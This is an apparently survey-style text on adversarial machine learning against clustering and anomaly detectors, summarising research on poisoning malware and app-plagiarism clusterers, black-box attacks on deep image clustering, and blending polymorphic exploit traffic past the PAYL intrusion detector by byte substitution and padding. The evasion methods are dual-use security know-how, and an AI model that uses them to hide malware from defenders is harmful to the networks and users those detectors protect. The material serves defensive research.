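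The injected samples had to be malware because someone who collects malware discards harmless files, perhaps with a simple antivirus scan, and a discarded file cannot damage the clusters. The attacker therefore took an existing malicious program and only added events to it, which left its original instructions intact. The attacker did not need the programs to infect anyone, only to be kept in the collection.

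This rule changes how the attacker builds a bridge. The midpoint between two different lists of ones and zeros contains halves, and a program cannot half perform an action. The attacker instead copies one of the two programs and adds events from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. Suppose one program only writes files and the other only opens network connections. They are 1.41 apart, and a program that does both is 0.77 from each. In more complex cases, the copy can end up farther from the two programs than they are from each other, so it does not connect them.

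For each test, the researchers split the data in half, used one half to set the cut, and attacked the other. In the older collection, injecting 2% of samples, around 30 programs, reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5. At 5%, everything fell into a single cluster.

The clusters merged here, whereas in the 2013 experiments they broke up. The office example explains why. Malheur's cut came from clean data and stayed fixed, so it couldn't be lowered to undo the mergers. A fixed cut is also closer to how a tool runs in practice. The attacker in this experiment knew the cut, but Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker who didn't could guess a low value and use more samples, spaced more closely.

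The attack did less well on the newer collection, where it never merged all the clusters. Eventually the available bridges were too far from the programs they had to connect, and Malheur put the bridges in clusters of their own. The researchers suggest, only as a starting point for further study, that having fewer features limited the attacker. This seems a weak explanation, since the newer collection had 78 features and the older one had 85. Even so, the distance from the original clustering reached 250 for the 329 samples under attack. Under the pair-counting formula, this means that about 31,000 of 54,000 pairs had changed.

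The attacker did not need to know which malware families the data contained. A version of the attack that used the true families to pick the most harmful bridges did about as well as the versions that only maximised $d_c$. The attack can also lead to missed infections, false alarms, and slower clean-up of infected machines, because analysts use the clusters to write signatures and removal tools.

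### AnDarwin: an attack on the defender's confidence

Crussell and Kegelmeyer used poisoning for a different purpose. In their "confidence attack", the adversary corrupts the clusters until the defender stops trusting the system. The defender may abandon it or, worse in their view, keep using it and waste time on false alarms. They targeted AnDarwin, the detector of plagiarised Android apps, in which every merger of two honest developers' clusters produces a false accusation. They note that AnDarwin's designers had prepared for attackers who disguise an app's code but not for attackers who target the analysis.

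The attack places a row of points, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer call data mines, between two clusters. AnDarwin represents each app as a set of features taken from its code. The Jaccard similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. AnDarwin counts two apps as neighbours if their similarity is at least some threshold $T$.

The number of mines follows from $T$. Suppose two apps have the same number of features and share none. The attacker starts with a copy of the first app and replaces a fraction $x$ of its features with features of the second. The new app shares $1-x$ of the features with the old one, and together they have $1+x$, so their similarity is $(1-x)/(1+x)$. Setting this equal to $T$ gives the largest step allowed, $x = (1-T)/(1+T)$. Crossing the whole gap takes $1/x$ steps, and the last step lands on the second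 app itself, so the attacker has to make

$$\frac{1+T}{1-T} - 1$$

new apps. At a threshold of 0.8, each step replaces a ninth of the features and the bridge needs eight mines. At 0.9 it needs 18. These are upper bounds, since apps that already share features lie closer together.

Raising DBSCAN's other setting, the minimum number of neighbours for a core item, can also make the attack more work. The formula above covers minimums of 2 and 3. In Crussell and Kegelmeyer, *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, the attacker meets a higher minimum by spacing the mines more closely, so that each one has enough neighbours on either side. With a minimum of 5 and a threshold of 0.8, the bridge takes about 17 mines, plus up to ten more to make the two end points core items. Raising the minimum from 3 to 5 roughly doubles or triples the attacker's work. But raising either the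 minimum or the threshold also makes AnDarwin miss real plagiarism. Crussell and Kegelmeyer conclude that a defender who relies on DBSCAN's settings can do little in response.

They tested the attack on 273 clusters containing 1,394 apps in total. Even a few mergers greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection, which fell especially quickly when the attacker started with the largest clusters. None of the bridges merged a cluster by accident, which they attribute to how thinly apps are spread over the feature space. The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between clusterings, was much more sensitive to the attack than two other such measures.

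Crussell and Kegelmeyer also found a way to clean the data. The defender creates mines for made-up mergers, trains a classifier to recognise injected apps by how much they look like outliers, and then removes the apps it flags in the real data. Training on as few as five made-up mergers restored accuracy almost completely, and the method still worked when the attacker had made more mergers than the defender assumed. Its results were less consistent when the attacker had merged many clusters, largest first. In every test, the defender also assumed the correct order of attack, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer say a real defender probably wouldn't know. They leave the case of an unknown order to later work.

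### Other algorithms and less informed attackers

Single linkage and DBSCAN both build clusters by chaining together close neighbours, so an attacker can merge two clusters by adding a bridge of points between them. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members, so one close pair is not enough to merge them. Biggio, Bulò and colleagues (2014) nevertheless designed a poisoning attack against complete linkage, and in *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* they report that it worked on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits.

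All of these attackers know the algorithm, but the black-box attacker of Cinà and colleagues does not, and can only submit data and see the resulting clusters. This attacker also changes samples already in the dataset instead of adding new ones. A genetic search keeps a pool of possible alterations, picks one with a good score, mixes it with the latest attempt, makes a few random changes, and submits the result. The score rewards changing the clustering and penalises altering many features or altering any feature by a large amount. To save time, the search only pushes samples from a chosen victim cluster towards the centroid of another cluster. It stopped after 110 submissions.

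Cinà and colleagues ran the attack on images of clothing, colour photographs and newsgroup posts, against k-means and other algorithms that do not chain neighbours together. The quality of the clusters fell in every case, although k-means held up better than spectral clustering. In one test with handwritten 2s and 3s, altering a single image led the algorithm to put about 12 images in the wrong cluster. The attack also worked when the attacker prepared it on a surrogate sample of the clothing images, without seeing the defender's own. Biggio and colleagues expected that methods based on averages might resist poisoning better than single linkage does. That may be true, but these results show that such methods are still vulnerable.

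Submitting the whole dataset 110 times is slow when the dataset is large. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation. It attacks HDBSCAN\*, a relative of DBSCAN that chooses a suitable radius for each region of the data. Sonic clusters the untouched samples once, then updates the result only for the samples the attacker changes, using a faster algorithm that approximates HDBSCAN\*. When the attacker controlled 1% of the samples, Sonic was about 27 times faster than the older method on 4,000 images of digits and 84 times faster on a larger set of photographs. At 10%, it was between 8 and 22 times faster. Despite the approximation, it damaged HDBSCAN\*'s clusters about as much as the older method did. Unlike the attacker of Cinà and colleagues, Sonic's attacker knows how the target algorithm works, and the speed depends on having an algorithm that can update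 its clusters in this way.

Villani and colleagues also tested samples prepared for one algorithm against others. They measured agreement with the clean result on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On one dataset, altering 1% of the samples lowered single linkage's score to 0.04, while complete linkage stayed at 1.00. Attacking complete linkage directly lowered its score only to 0.98. When the attacker could alter 10% of the samples, and by larger amounts, the score for complete linkage fell to 0.69.

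This result is compatible with the success of the 2014 attack on complete linkage, because that attack was designed for complete linkage, while the attacks it resists were designed for methods that chain neighbours. Since an attacker often doesn't know which algorithm a defender uses, the choice of algorithm gives some protection against poisoning. It may give less protection against hiding, because a sample that becomes nearly identical to a harmless one will be clustered with it under almost any algorithm.

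### The two attacks compared

| | Obfuscation | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get chosen malicious samples into a harmless cluster | Make the clusters useless to the defender |
| Whose grouping changes | The attacker's own samples | Other people's samples |
| Must the samples stay malicious? | Yes, because the attacker still needs them to work | Not for the attack itself, but a malware collection may accept only malware |
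| What limits the attacker | How far each sample can change before it stops working | How many samples the attacker can add or alter |
| What the defender notices | Ideally nothing; one harmless cluster grows a little | Merged or broken clusters, false alarms, poor signatures |

The last row matters most in practice. A defender whose 40 malware clusters have become one knows that something is wrong, even without knowing which samples caused it. In a confidence attack, the adversary wants the defender to notice. Successful obfuscation leaves a plausible set of clusters, so nobody has a reason to look for a cause. A defender checking for signs of poisoning, such as a sudden change in the number of clusters, would have missed most of what happened to the 3s. Their disappearance reduced four clusters to three, but a defender who had never seen the unaltered 3s would have expected three.

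Poisoning and obfuscation also limit the attacker differently. A poisoner can sacrifice every sample, so the main limit is the number of samples, whereas an attacker hiding malware has to keep it working, and sending more samples does not make that easier. The attacker against Malheur falls between the two, because the programs had to remain malware but did not have to carry out their attacks successfully.

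### Should aim or timing define the attacks?

The table separates the attacks by what the attacker wants. Research on models trained on labelled data often separates attacks by when they happen instead. A causative attack changes the data a system learns from. An exploratory attack, such as evasion, changes only the data given to the system after training. The review by Mohus and Li likewise distinguishes attacks on systems in training from those on systems in production.

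Under that scheme, Biggio and colleagues classify both obfuscation and poisoning as causative, because they argue that clustering has no test phase. The only exploratory attack they allow for tries to learn about the algorithm, possibly without altering any data.

Later authors have used "poisoning" more broadly. Villani and colleagues define it as injecting or manipulating a few data points to make the clusters inaccurate or misleading, which also describes the hidden 3s. Cinà and colleagues say they share the aims of poisoning, but their attacker pushes samples from one cluster towards another, much like the attacker in the digit experiment. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* applies the word to an attacker who injects harmless samples so that a later attack passes as normal. Biggio and colleagues would call that outcome an integrity violation, which they associate with hiding.

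Besides forming clusters, Malheur can compare a new program with clusters it formed earlier and assign the program to one of them if it is close enough to a member. This gives it a test phase, so the type of attack depends on timing. A malware author who alters a program is obfuscating it if Malheur has not yet formed its clusters, but evading if it has.

The difference can affect how well the sample hides. When the infected office computer slowed to 19 contacts a minute and k-means included it in the clustering, it lay 2.75 from the servers' centroid, and the farthest real server lay 2.25 away. If k-means had fixed the centroid earlier, from the three servers alone, those distances would have been 3.67 and 1.67. Including the infected computer in the clustering pulls the centroid towards it. A defender can prevent this by forming clusters only from data collected before the attacker was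 present, if such data exist.

But timing cannot distinguish obfuscation from poisoning in a system that clusters each new batch from scratch. The hidden 3s and the two images that wrecked the digit clusters would reach such a system at the same time and by the same route. They differ only in the attacker's aim, and therefore in whose samples are grouped differently. For most of the experiments so far, aim is the better way to distinguish the two attacks, while timing matters for deciding where to put a defence.

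Aim alone doesn't separate obfuscation from poisoning, because an attacker can damage a grouping in order to hide. The harmless samples in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* change what the detector learns so that something else can get through. Sorting by aim alone would put that attack with obfuscation, although the injected samples contain nothing malicious. If timing were the only criterion, the attack would belong with the one on AnDarwin, although the attacker wants the detector to keep looking reliable. An accurate description therefore needs both aim and timing. The same is true of backdoor attacks, in which planted training samples teach a model a secret trigger.

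A single sample can also be hidden in another cluster and change how other samples are grouped. At budgets of 3 to 4 in the digit experiment, some of the altered 3s joined the 6s and connected the remaining 3s to them. Biggio and colleagues count this as obfuscation because the remaining 3s also belonged to the attacker.

The earlier example on a line shows why it matters who owns the samples. Ten samples lie at 0, a harmless cluster of, for example, 20 samples has its nearest member at 5, and the defender cuts at 2.6. Moving one of the ten to 2.5 merges everything. If all ten belong to the attacker, this is perfect obfuscation, because there are no wrong pairs relative to the target and the 20 harmless samples are still together. If the nine samples left at 0 instead came from an unrelated criminal and were already in the defender's collection, the attacker's one added sample at 2.5 merges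 two of the defender's original clusters. This makes 9 × 20 = 180 wrong pairs, so it is poisoning by the formula. The points are in the same places in both cases and the algorithm returns the same cluster, so the defender can't tell from the result whether someone was hiding malware or sabotaging the analysis.

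## Images that mislead clustering models the attacker cannot see

The attacker who hid the 3s had perfect knowledge, which few real attackers have. Chhabra and colleagues designed a black-box attack, which doesn't require knowing the algorithm. A later attack extends the idea to neural networks that cluster photographs, though in both cases the attacker still needs the data.

### One altered sample that moves its neighbours

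The first attack deals with two clusters at a time and alters a single sample. The attacker knows roughly how the defender measures distance. They calculate the centroid of the cluster they want to enlarge and pick the closest member of the other cluster. They then try out changes to that sample, keeping each feature within its own limit, and rerun the clustering after each change. They score each result with $d_c$, the pair-counting distance. Because $d_c$ changes only when a sample switches clusters, there is no slope to follow, so the attacker fits a smooth surface to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next change.

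The altered sample may even stay in its own cluster. The attacker wants other, unaltered samples to change cluster. Chhabra and colleagues call these spill-over samples and explain why k-means can produce them.

Suppose a cluster has $n_1$ members and centroid $c_1$. The attacker takes a member $x$ on the side facing the other cluster and moves it exactly onto that cluster's centroid, $c_2$. Adding a point at the average doesn't change the average, so $c_2$ stays where it is. But the first cluster has lost a member on its near side, and its centroid retreats to $c_1'$:

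$$c_1 - c_1' = \frac{x - c_1}{n_1 - 1}.$$

The boundary, halfway between the centroids, retreats too. An untouched sample $y$ changes cluster if

$$\lVert y-c_2\rVert^2 - \lVert y-c_1\rVert^2 \;<\; \lVert c_1-c_1'\rVert^2 + 2\,\langle y-c_1,\; c_1-c_1'\rangle .$$

The left side is the margin by which $y$ was closer to its own centroid, in squared distance. The right side is how much $y$'s squared distance from that centroid has grown. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when $y$ lies on the side that the centroid is moving away from.

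For example, suppose one group of samples is at 0, 2, 7 and 7, and another is at 10 and 11. If k-means starts with centroids at 4 and 10.5, it stops immediately, because these are already the averages of the two groups. The boundary is at 7.25. The attacker then moves one of the 7s to 10.5. The three samples left in the first group average 3, so the boundary falls to 6.75 and the other 7 changes cluster.

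This works only if some sample lies close enough to the boundary, and removing a sample moves the centroid less as the cluster grows. In a cluster of 200, the centroid moves by 1/199 of its distance from the removed sample. Consistent with this, the attack on k-means moved two of 140 wheat kernels and five of 400 hand postures into a different cluster, including the altered sample in each case.

The attack was more effective against Ward's method, which builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. In one set of small digit images, altering a single 4 moved 24 of 363 images, and altering a single 9 moved 21 of 354. On MNIST, the totals were 11 and 2 out of 400. Chhabra and colleagues have no proof for Ward's method. The larger numbers may arise because a single sample can change an early merger and so move a whole branch of the tree to the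 other side.

They also wanted to stop a defender from discarding the altered sample as an outlier. To measure how typical a point $x$ is of a cluster with average $\bar{x}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, they used its Mahalanobis depth:

$$\mathcal{D}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + (x-\bar{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}.$$

A point's depth in a cluster is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 far away, with distance scaled to the cluster's spread in each direction. A point in the empty space between two clusters, such as a bridge, has a low total depth across all clusters. Images have too many pixels for this calculation, so the attacker computes the depth for each pixel separately and keeps the lowest value. The altered sample must score above the bottom tenth of the dataset.

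This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a test that checks one pixel at a time can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. The most effective samples were also the least typical. The altered 4 that moved 24 images scored right at the limit, while the MNIST image that moved only two scored higher than about 83% of the data. These results suggest a trade-off between effectiveness and typicality, but four experiments on different digits are too few to establish one.

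Someone hiding malware could sacrifice one sample to make others spill over into another cluster, much as Biggio and colleagues suggested for bridges. But against k-means, only samples already near the boundary would move. Any misgrouped sample also counts as a success, whoever owns it. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of a plagiarised app that causes other apps to be put in the wrong cluster, so that users lose confidence in AnDarwin.

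### When a change cannot alter the clusters

A defender would like to know in advance which changes are harmless. Zheng and Li derive a guarantee of this kind for convex clustering, which chooses the centroid $y_i$ of each sample $x_i$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert y_i - x_i\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert .$$

The second sum pulls centroids together, with a strength set by $\gamma$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair. The pull must be strong enough to bring each cluster's centroids to a single position, but not so strong that it merges the clusters.

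With two clusters and all weights equal to 1, $\gamma$ must be at least as large as the following ratio for each cluster: the distance between the two members farthest apart, divided by the number of members. It must also be less than the distance between the clusters' averages divided by the total number of samples. If $\gamma$ still lies between these limits after an attack, the grouping has not changed.

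For the points at 0, 2, 10 and 14, the limits are 2 and 2.75. If a defender had fixed $\gamma$ at 2.5 before the attack, the guarantee would hold only when the third point was between 9 and 19. This range is narrower than the one given earlier for an analyst who can adjust $\gamma$ afterwards.

If the two clusters are the same size, a suitable $\gamma$ exists within the limits only when each cluster is narrower than half the distance between the averages. A sample close to switching clusters breaks this condition, because it is already about that far from its own cluster's average. The guarantee therefore covers compact, well-separated clusters, but not those with samples near the boundary that an attacker could exploit.

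Zheng and Li tested convex clustering on one measurement, petal width, from 100 iris flowers, and added the same amount to the widths of five of them. No flower changed cluster for amounts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers changed at once, so at least one of them was unaltered. No petal in this dataset is wider than 2.5 centimetres, so unless Zheng and Li rescaled the data, many of the changes they tested would be impossible in a real flower, which makes the range less impressive. They assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge and left black-box attacks to future work.

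### Attacking deep clustering models

Deep clustering models use a neural network, trained without labels, to turn an image into an embedding and then into a list of probabilities, one for each cluster. Developers train the network once and then freeze it, so a new image can't shift the clusters. This makes spill-over impossible, and an attack on a frozen model is a form of evasion.

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, presented what they call the first black-box attack on such models. The attacker has the dataset and can submit images and read the probabilities, but doesn't know which model produces them. Let $M_i$ be the probabilities for an image $X_i$, and $\mathcal{C}(X_i+\delta)$ the probabilities after the attacker adds a change $\delta$. The attacker looks for

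$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert M_i - \mathcal{C}(X_i+\delta)\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is a perturbation budget, chosen so that the image still looks normal to a person.

The attacker trains a neural network called a generator, which takes an image and produces a change to add to it. Training rewards the generator for moving the probabilities and penalises it for exceeding the budget. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered images from originals, and the generator also learns to fool it. Once trained, the generator can alter any similar image without another query, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the problem separately for each one.

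Each query is a batch of 256 images. Attacking a model called NNM took 2,320 queries on one dataset and 11,360 on another, or about 590,000 and 2.9 million image submissions. Chhabra and colleagues describe the number of queries as minimal, but a service that limits uploads would make the attack slow or impossible.

They attacked six models on three collections of small colour photographs and altered every image in the test set. The table shows normalised mutual information before and after the attack. This measure is 1 when the clusters match the true categories exactly and 0 when they contain no information about them.

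| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.03 | 0.76 → 0.03 |
| MiCE | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| NNM | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.70 → 0.22 |
| SCAN | 0.71 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.10 | 0.67 → 0.16 |
| SPICE | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.14 |
| RUC | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.25 |

High accuracy on clean images gave little protection. SPICE, the best of the six, put 94% of STL-10 images in the right cluster before the attack and 16% after it. Larger budgets did more damage until the scores levelled off near zero, with no reversal like the one in the digit experiment.

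### Transfer to other models and to a commercial service

An attacker who can't query the target can prepare images on a surrogate model and hope they also work on the target. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced this kind of test for clustering. Cinà and colleagues found that samples they prepared against clustering algorithms also misled classifiers trained on labelled data. Most altered images transferred well among the deep clustering models, but images prepared for either SPICE or CC had much less effect on the other. Chhabra and colleagues don't know why.

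They then attacked Face++, a commercial service that sorts photographs of faces by person. It returns only the final groups, not the probabilities needed to train the generator. The researchers therefore trained a CC model as a surrogate on a public collection of faces, with 500 images of each of 28 people, and trained the generator against this surrogate. Upload limits kept the test to ten images per person. Over ten random selections, the average score fell from about 0.97 for the original images to about 0.62 for the altered ones.

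The drop is much smaller than the surrogate experiments might suggest, but the attacker knew nothing about how Face++ works. The attacker did have a large advantage, because the surrogate's training data included the same photographs they later uploaded. Chhabra and colleagues list the need for the dataset as one of the attack's limitations.

These experiments do not show an attacker concealing a malicious act. The attacker altered every image and counted any wrong cluster as a success, but someone hiding needs to reach a particular harmless cluster, and this attacker could not choose the cluster. Most of the altered STL-10 images ended up in SPICE's "cat" cluster, and most of the altered faces ended up in the clusters of two people. A defender would notice so many images landing in so few clusters. An attacker who altered only a few images of their own would not cause this, because a frozen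 model handles each image separately.

Chhabra and colleagues note that an attacker could aim for a chosen cluster by replacing $M_i$ with a list that has a 1 for that cluster and 0 for the rest, and moving the probabilities towards it. Hiding an image in a chosen cluster may well be feasible, since small changes can move images between clusters. But their main results are all for the untargeted version, so they don't show how often this would work or how large the changes would have to be.

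### Why the two defences failed

The first defence screened images before clustering. Chhabra and colleagues used SSD, an anomaly detector that learns embeddings from unlabelled images and flags any image whose embedding lies too far from the rest. They took 8,000 images at a time and altered each with 50% probability. Over 100 trials, SSD caught an average of about 12% of the altered images from CIFAR-10, 19% from CIFAR-100 and 12% from STL-10.

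These detectors are good at spotting images from a different source, such as a street sign in a collection of animals. But an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the budget keeps it close to the original. To check this explanation, the researchers reduced the images to the three directions in which they varied most, and found that altered and original images overlapped almost completely. This is fairly weak evidence, because a small change could easily be invisible in those three directions and still show up in others.

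The second defence was RUC, an add-on that retrains a clustering model, in this experiment SCAN, partly on altered images so that it learns to group them correctly. The attacker needed larger changes to lower the scores of SCAN with RUC than those of SCAN alone. After the attack, SCAN with RUC still grouped 30% of STL-10 images correctly, compared with 22% for SCAN alone, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse, with 33% against 48%.

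RUC's designers had tested it only against images altered by methods made for supervised classifiers. The generator produced a different kind of change, and the attacker trained it against RUC after the retraining was finished. An attacker who can keep sending queries can train a generator against any fixed defence in this way. Chhabra and colleagues suggest retraining on images from their own generator, which would take a lot of computing power. They did not report testing this, and an attacker could respond by training a new generator.

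### Newer models and defences

Many recent methods start from a large model trained on images and their captions instead of training a network from scratch, and some also use words to guide the clustering. *VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on 15 datasets, using test images in which each colour value had changed by at most 8 steps out of 255. After the attack, the best method without language averaged 47.3% accuracy. Six of the eight language-assisted methods equalled or beat the best result without language on at least two of three measures.

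Most of that advantage came from higher scores on clean images. Relative to those scores, the language-assisted methods lost about as much as the others, and several lost more than 40% on the adjusted Rand index. Scores generally fell less than in the 2022 experiments, but this doesn't show that newer methods are safer, because Hu and colleagues used an existing attack, AnyAttack, whereas Chhabra and colleagues trained a generator against each model. The methods also shared the same underlying image model in the main tests, so an attacker who learned to mislead that model might mislead all of them.

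*Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) proposes a defence for embeddings used for clustering. Ke found that existing defences for such embeddings could not be reused in this setting, and that defences adapted from classifiers gave unsatisfactory results. The proposed method retrains on altered images and uses several models together, and it did much better than the adapted defences on three datasets. A stricter test would be the one RUC failed, in which the attacker trains against the finished defence. Retraining also assumes clean training data, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attacker who plants a hidden trigger in a clustering model while leaving its results on clean images intact.

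## Network traffic that imitates or shifts the normal profile

Some intrusion detectors learn a single cluster of normal network traffic and flag anything too far from its centre. An attacker can get past such a detector by making the attack traffic resemble normal traffic or by gradually moving the centre towards the attack. *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) also draws this distinction. Imitation is a form of evasion because the detector has already learned its profile, while moving the centre is poisoning intended to hide the attack.

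### PAYL and its profile of byte frequencies

Detectors that search for fixed strings from known attacks have trouble detecting polymorphic attacks, which change their bytes every time they are sent. But these attacks usually still differ from normal traffic. A web request consists mostly of letters, digits and punctuation, while machine code uses many byte values that rarely appear in text. PAYL, a detector by Wang and Stolfo, uses this difference.

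During training, PAYL records the average frequency $f(x_i)$ of each byte value $x_i$ in normal packets, along with its standard deviation $\sigma(x_i)$, which measures how much the frequency varies. It builds a separate profile for each packet length, then clusters the profiles to reduce their number. If $\hat f(x_i)$ is the frequency in a new packet $P$, the packet's score is

$$\text{score}(P)=\sum_i \frac{|\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)+\kappa},$$

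where the small constant $\kappa$ prevents division by zero. PAYL flags the packet if the score exceeds a threshold. A difference counts for more if the byte's frequency is normally steady. A second version of PAYL applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring bytes, which captures some of their order.

### How substitution and padding match the profile

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, showed how an attacker could imitate PAYL's profile. Their attacker already controls a machine that communicates with the target's network. The attacker watches normal traffic to the target and uses PAYL's own method to build a surrogate profile. They don't know the detector's exact threshold, but can estimate it from the number of false alarms operators usually tolerate.

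The attacker first replaces each byte of the malicious code with one that is common in normal traffic. A short decoder sent with the code reverses the replacement before the code runs. The attacker then pads the packet with extra bytes to correct the remaining differences in byte frequency.

In an example from Fogla and colleagues, normal traffic contains only the characters a, b and c, in shares of 30%, 40% and 30%. The malicious code has eight characters, four p's and four q's. If the attacker replaces every p with b and every q with a, half the result is a's. Padding can only dilute the a's, so the packet has to grow to more than 13 characters before their share falls to 30%. If the attacker instead replaces half the q's with a and half with c, the result has four b's, two a's and two c's. Adding one a and one c gives ten characters in exactly the normal proportions.

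The general rule follows from the most overused character. Let $L$ be the length of the code after substitution, and let

$$\delta = \max_i \frac{\hat f(x_i)}{f(x_i)}$$

be the largest ratio of actual to normal frequency. The shortest packet that matches the profile exactly has length $\delta L$, and the attacker has to add $L(\delta f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i))$ copies of each character. In the example, the first substitution gives $\delta = 0.5/0.3 = 1.67$ and the second gives $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. A good substitution is therefore one that overuses no character by much.

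This attacker can change the code's bytes completely because the decoder restores them, so a perturbation budget would not describe the attack well. The attacker who hid handwritten 3s, by contrast, had to keep them recognisable. The limits here are the size of the packet and the parts that substitution cannot disguise: the bytes that trigger the software flaw, the decoder and the substitution table. Fogla and colleagues subtract the bytes in these parts from the target profile and match the rest of the packet to what remains. If these parts alone push the score over the threshold, substitution cannot prevent detection.

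### What the experiments found

Fogla and colleagues recorded 15 days of web traffic to their university department in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker the traffic from the last day. The malicious code was 558 bytes long and targeted a flaw in Windows Media Services.

For comparison, they first disguised the attack with CLET, an existing tool that pads packets but does not substitute bytes. They found thresholds at which PAYL detected every CLET version. Their own blending attack scored far below those thresholds at every packet length they tried and against both versions of PAYL. The attacker needed little data because the surrogate profile settled after 8 to 14 packets for single bytes and 18 to 40 for byte pairs.

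They then chose the threshold by its false-alarm rate, the share of normal packets that PAYL would flag. A stricter threshold forces the attacker to spread the code over more packets, which leaves more room for padding in each. The table shows the smallest number of packets that evaded detection with the better of two substitution methods.

| False-alarm rate | 418 bytes, single / pairs | 730 bytes, single / pairs | 1,460 bytes, single / pairs |
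|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Two or three large packets were enough to hide the attack, even with PAYL set to flag one normal packet in ten, a false alarm rate that would make it unusable on a busy network. The extra length was only a small disadvantage for this attacker, because exploiting the flaw required about 10,000 bytes of data anyway. An attack that had to fit in one short packet would be harder to hide.

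Fogla and colleagues concluded that recording pairs of bytes gave only marginally better protection and needed far more storage. Attack packets scored higher on pairs, but so did normal packets, so the threshold also had to be higher. In several settings, the attacker needed fewer packets to evade the pair version.

The attacker had favourable conditions because the surrogate profile came from the same department's traffic, recorded immediately after the training period. An attacker who saw only one machine's traffic to the target might build a less accurate profile.

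### Why the best match is hard to find

To match single-byte frequencies, the attacker can rank the bytes in the code and in normal traffic by frequency, then replace each byte in the code with the byte of the same rank in normal traffic. This simple method was good enough in the experiments. Matching byte pairs is harder because replacing a byte changes every pair that contains it.

Fogla and Lee give the example of a small detector that accepts only the pairs ab, ba and bb, so a packet containing aa raises an alarm. Suppose the malicious code has the pattern x, y, x, x. Replacing x with a and y with b gives abaa, which contains aa, but the reverse substitution gives babb, which the detector accepts.

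With two characters, the attacker has two tables to try. With ten characters in the code and 80 in normal traffic, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ one-to-one tables. The pairs in the code can be drawn as one network of arrows and the pairs in normal traffic as another. The attacker has to place the first network inside the second so that every arrow lands on an arrow. This problem, called subgraph isomorphism, is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Fogla and colleagues used this to prove that finding a table that produces only normal pairs is also NP-complete. Matching the frequencies of the pairs as well is at least as hard.

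Fogla and Lee extended the result to a wide range of detectors that check the bytes in a packet. Finding the best match is hard even if the attacker uses only byte substitution or XOR, a simple form of encryption. But this gives defenders little protection, because an attacker only needs a score below the threshold, not the lowest possible one, and can accept a few abnormal pairs. Fogla and Lee also showed how to restate the problem so that existing solvers can find a nearly optimal answer, and described a faster search that improves a table step by step.

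A defender can make the search harder by keeping part of the profile secret. Fogla and colleagues suggest measuring pairs of bytes separated by a gap that the detector picks at random before training. An attacker who knows the design but not the gap cannot calculate which pairs to match. If the detector used several models with different gaps, the attacker would have to satisfy all of them at once, but each added model would require more computing power. Their early results suggest that the method works when the gap is small compared with the packet, which limits how many values an attacker has to guess. They also point to detectors that look for executable code inside packets. A normal byte profile does not conceal this code, but looking for it takes more computing power.

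### Moving the centre instead

Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, so many detectors update their profiles after deployment. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists this retraining as a separate point at which an attacker can poison a system.

Suppose a detector in the office watches the file servers. It keeps an average of the number of outside machines contacted per minute, currently 15, and accepts any reading within 10 of it. Each accepted reading moves the average a tenth of the way towards that reading. An infected server that contacted 30 machines would raise an alarm. If it contacts 25 instead, the detector accepts the reading and the average rises to 16. The server can then contact 26, 27, 28 and 29 machines over the next four minutes, which raises the average to 20, so the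 detector will now accept a reading of 30.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much data this takes. Their detector stores $n$ points, keeps their average $c$, and accepts a new point if it lies within a radius $r$ of $c$. The attacker knows all of this and can send new points but not change old ones. The most effective point lies where the line from $c$ towards the attack meets the edge of the accepted region.

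If the detector averages all past data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first attack point joins $n$ others and moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$, the second by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ attack points, the total shift is

$$r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

For large $n$ the two sides are almost equal, so the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points to move the centre by $D$ radii. This number grows exponentially with the distance.

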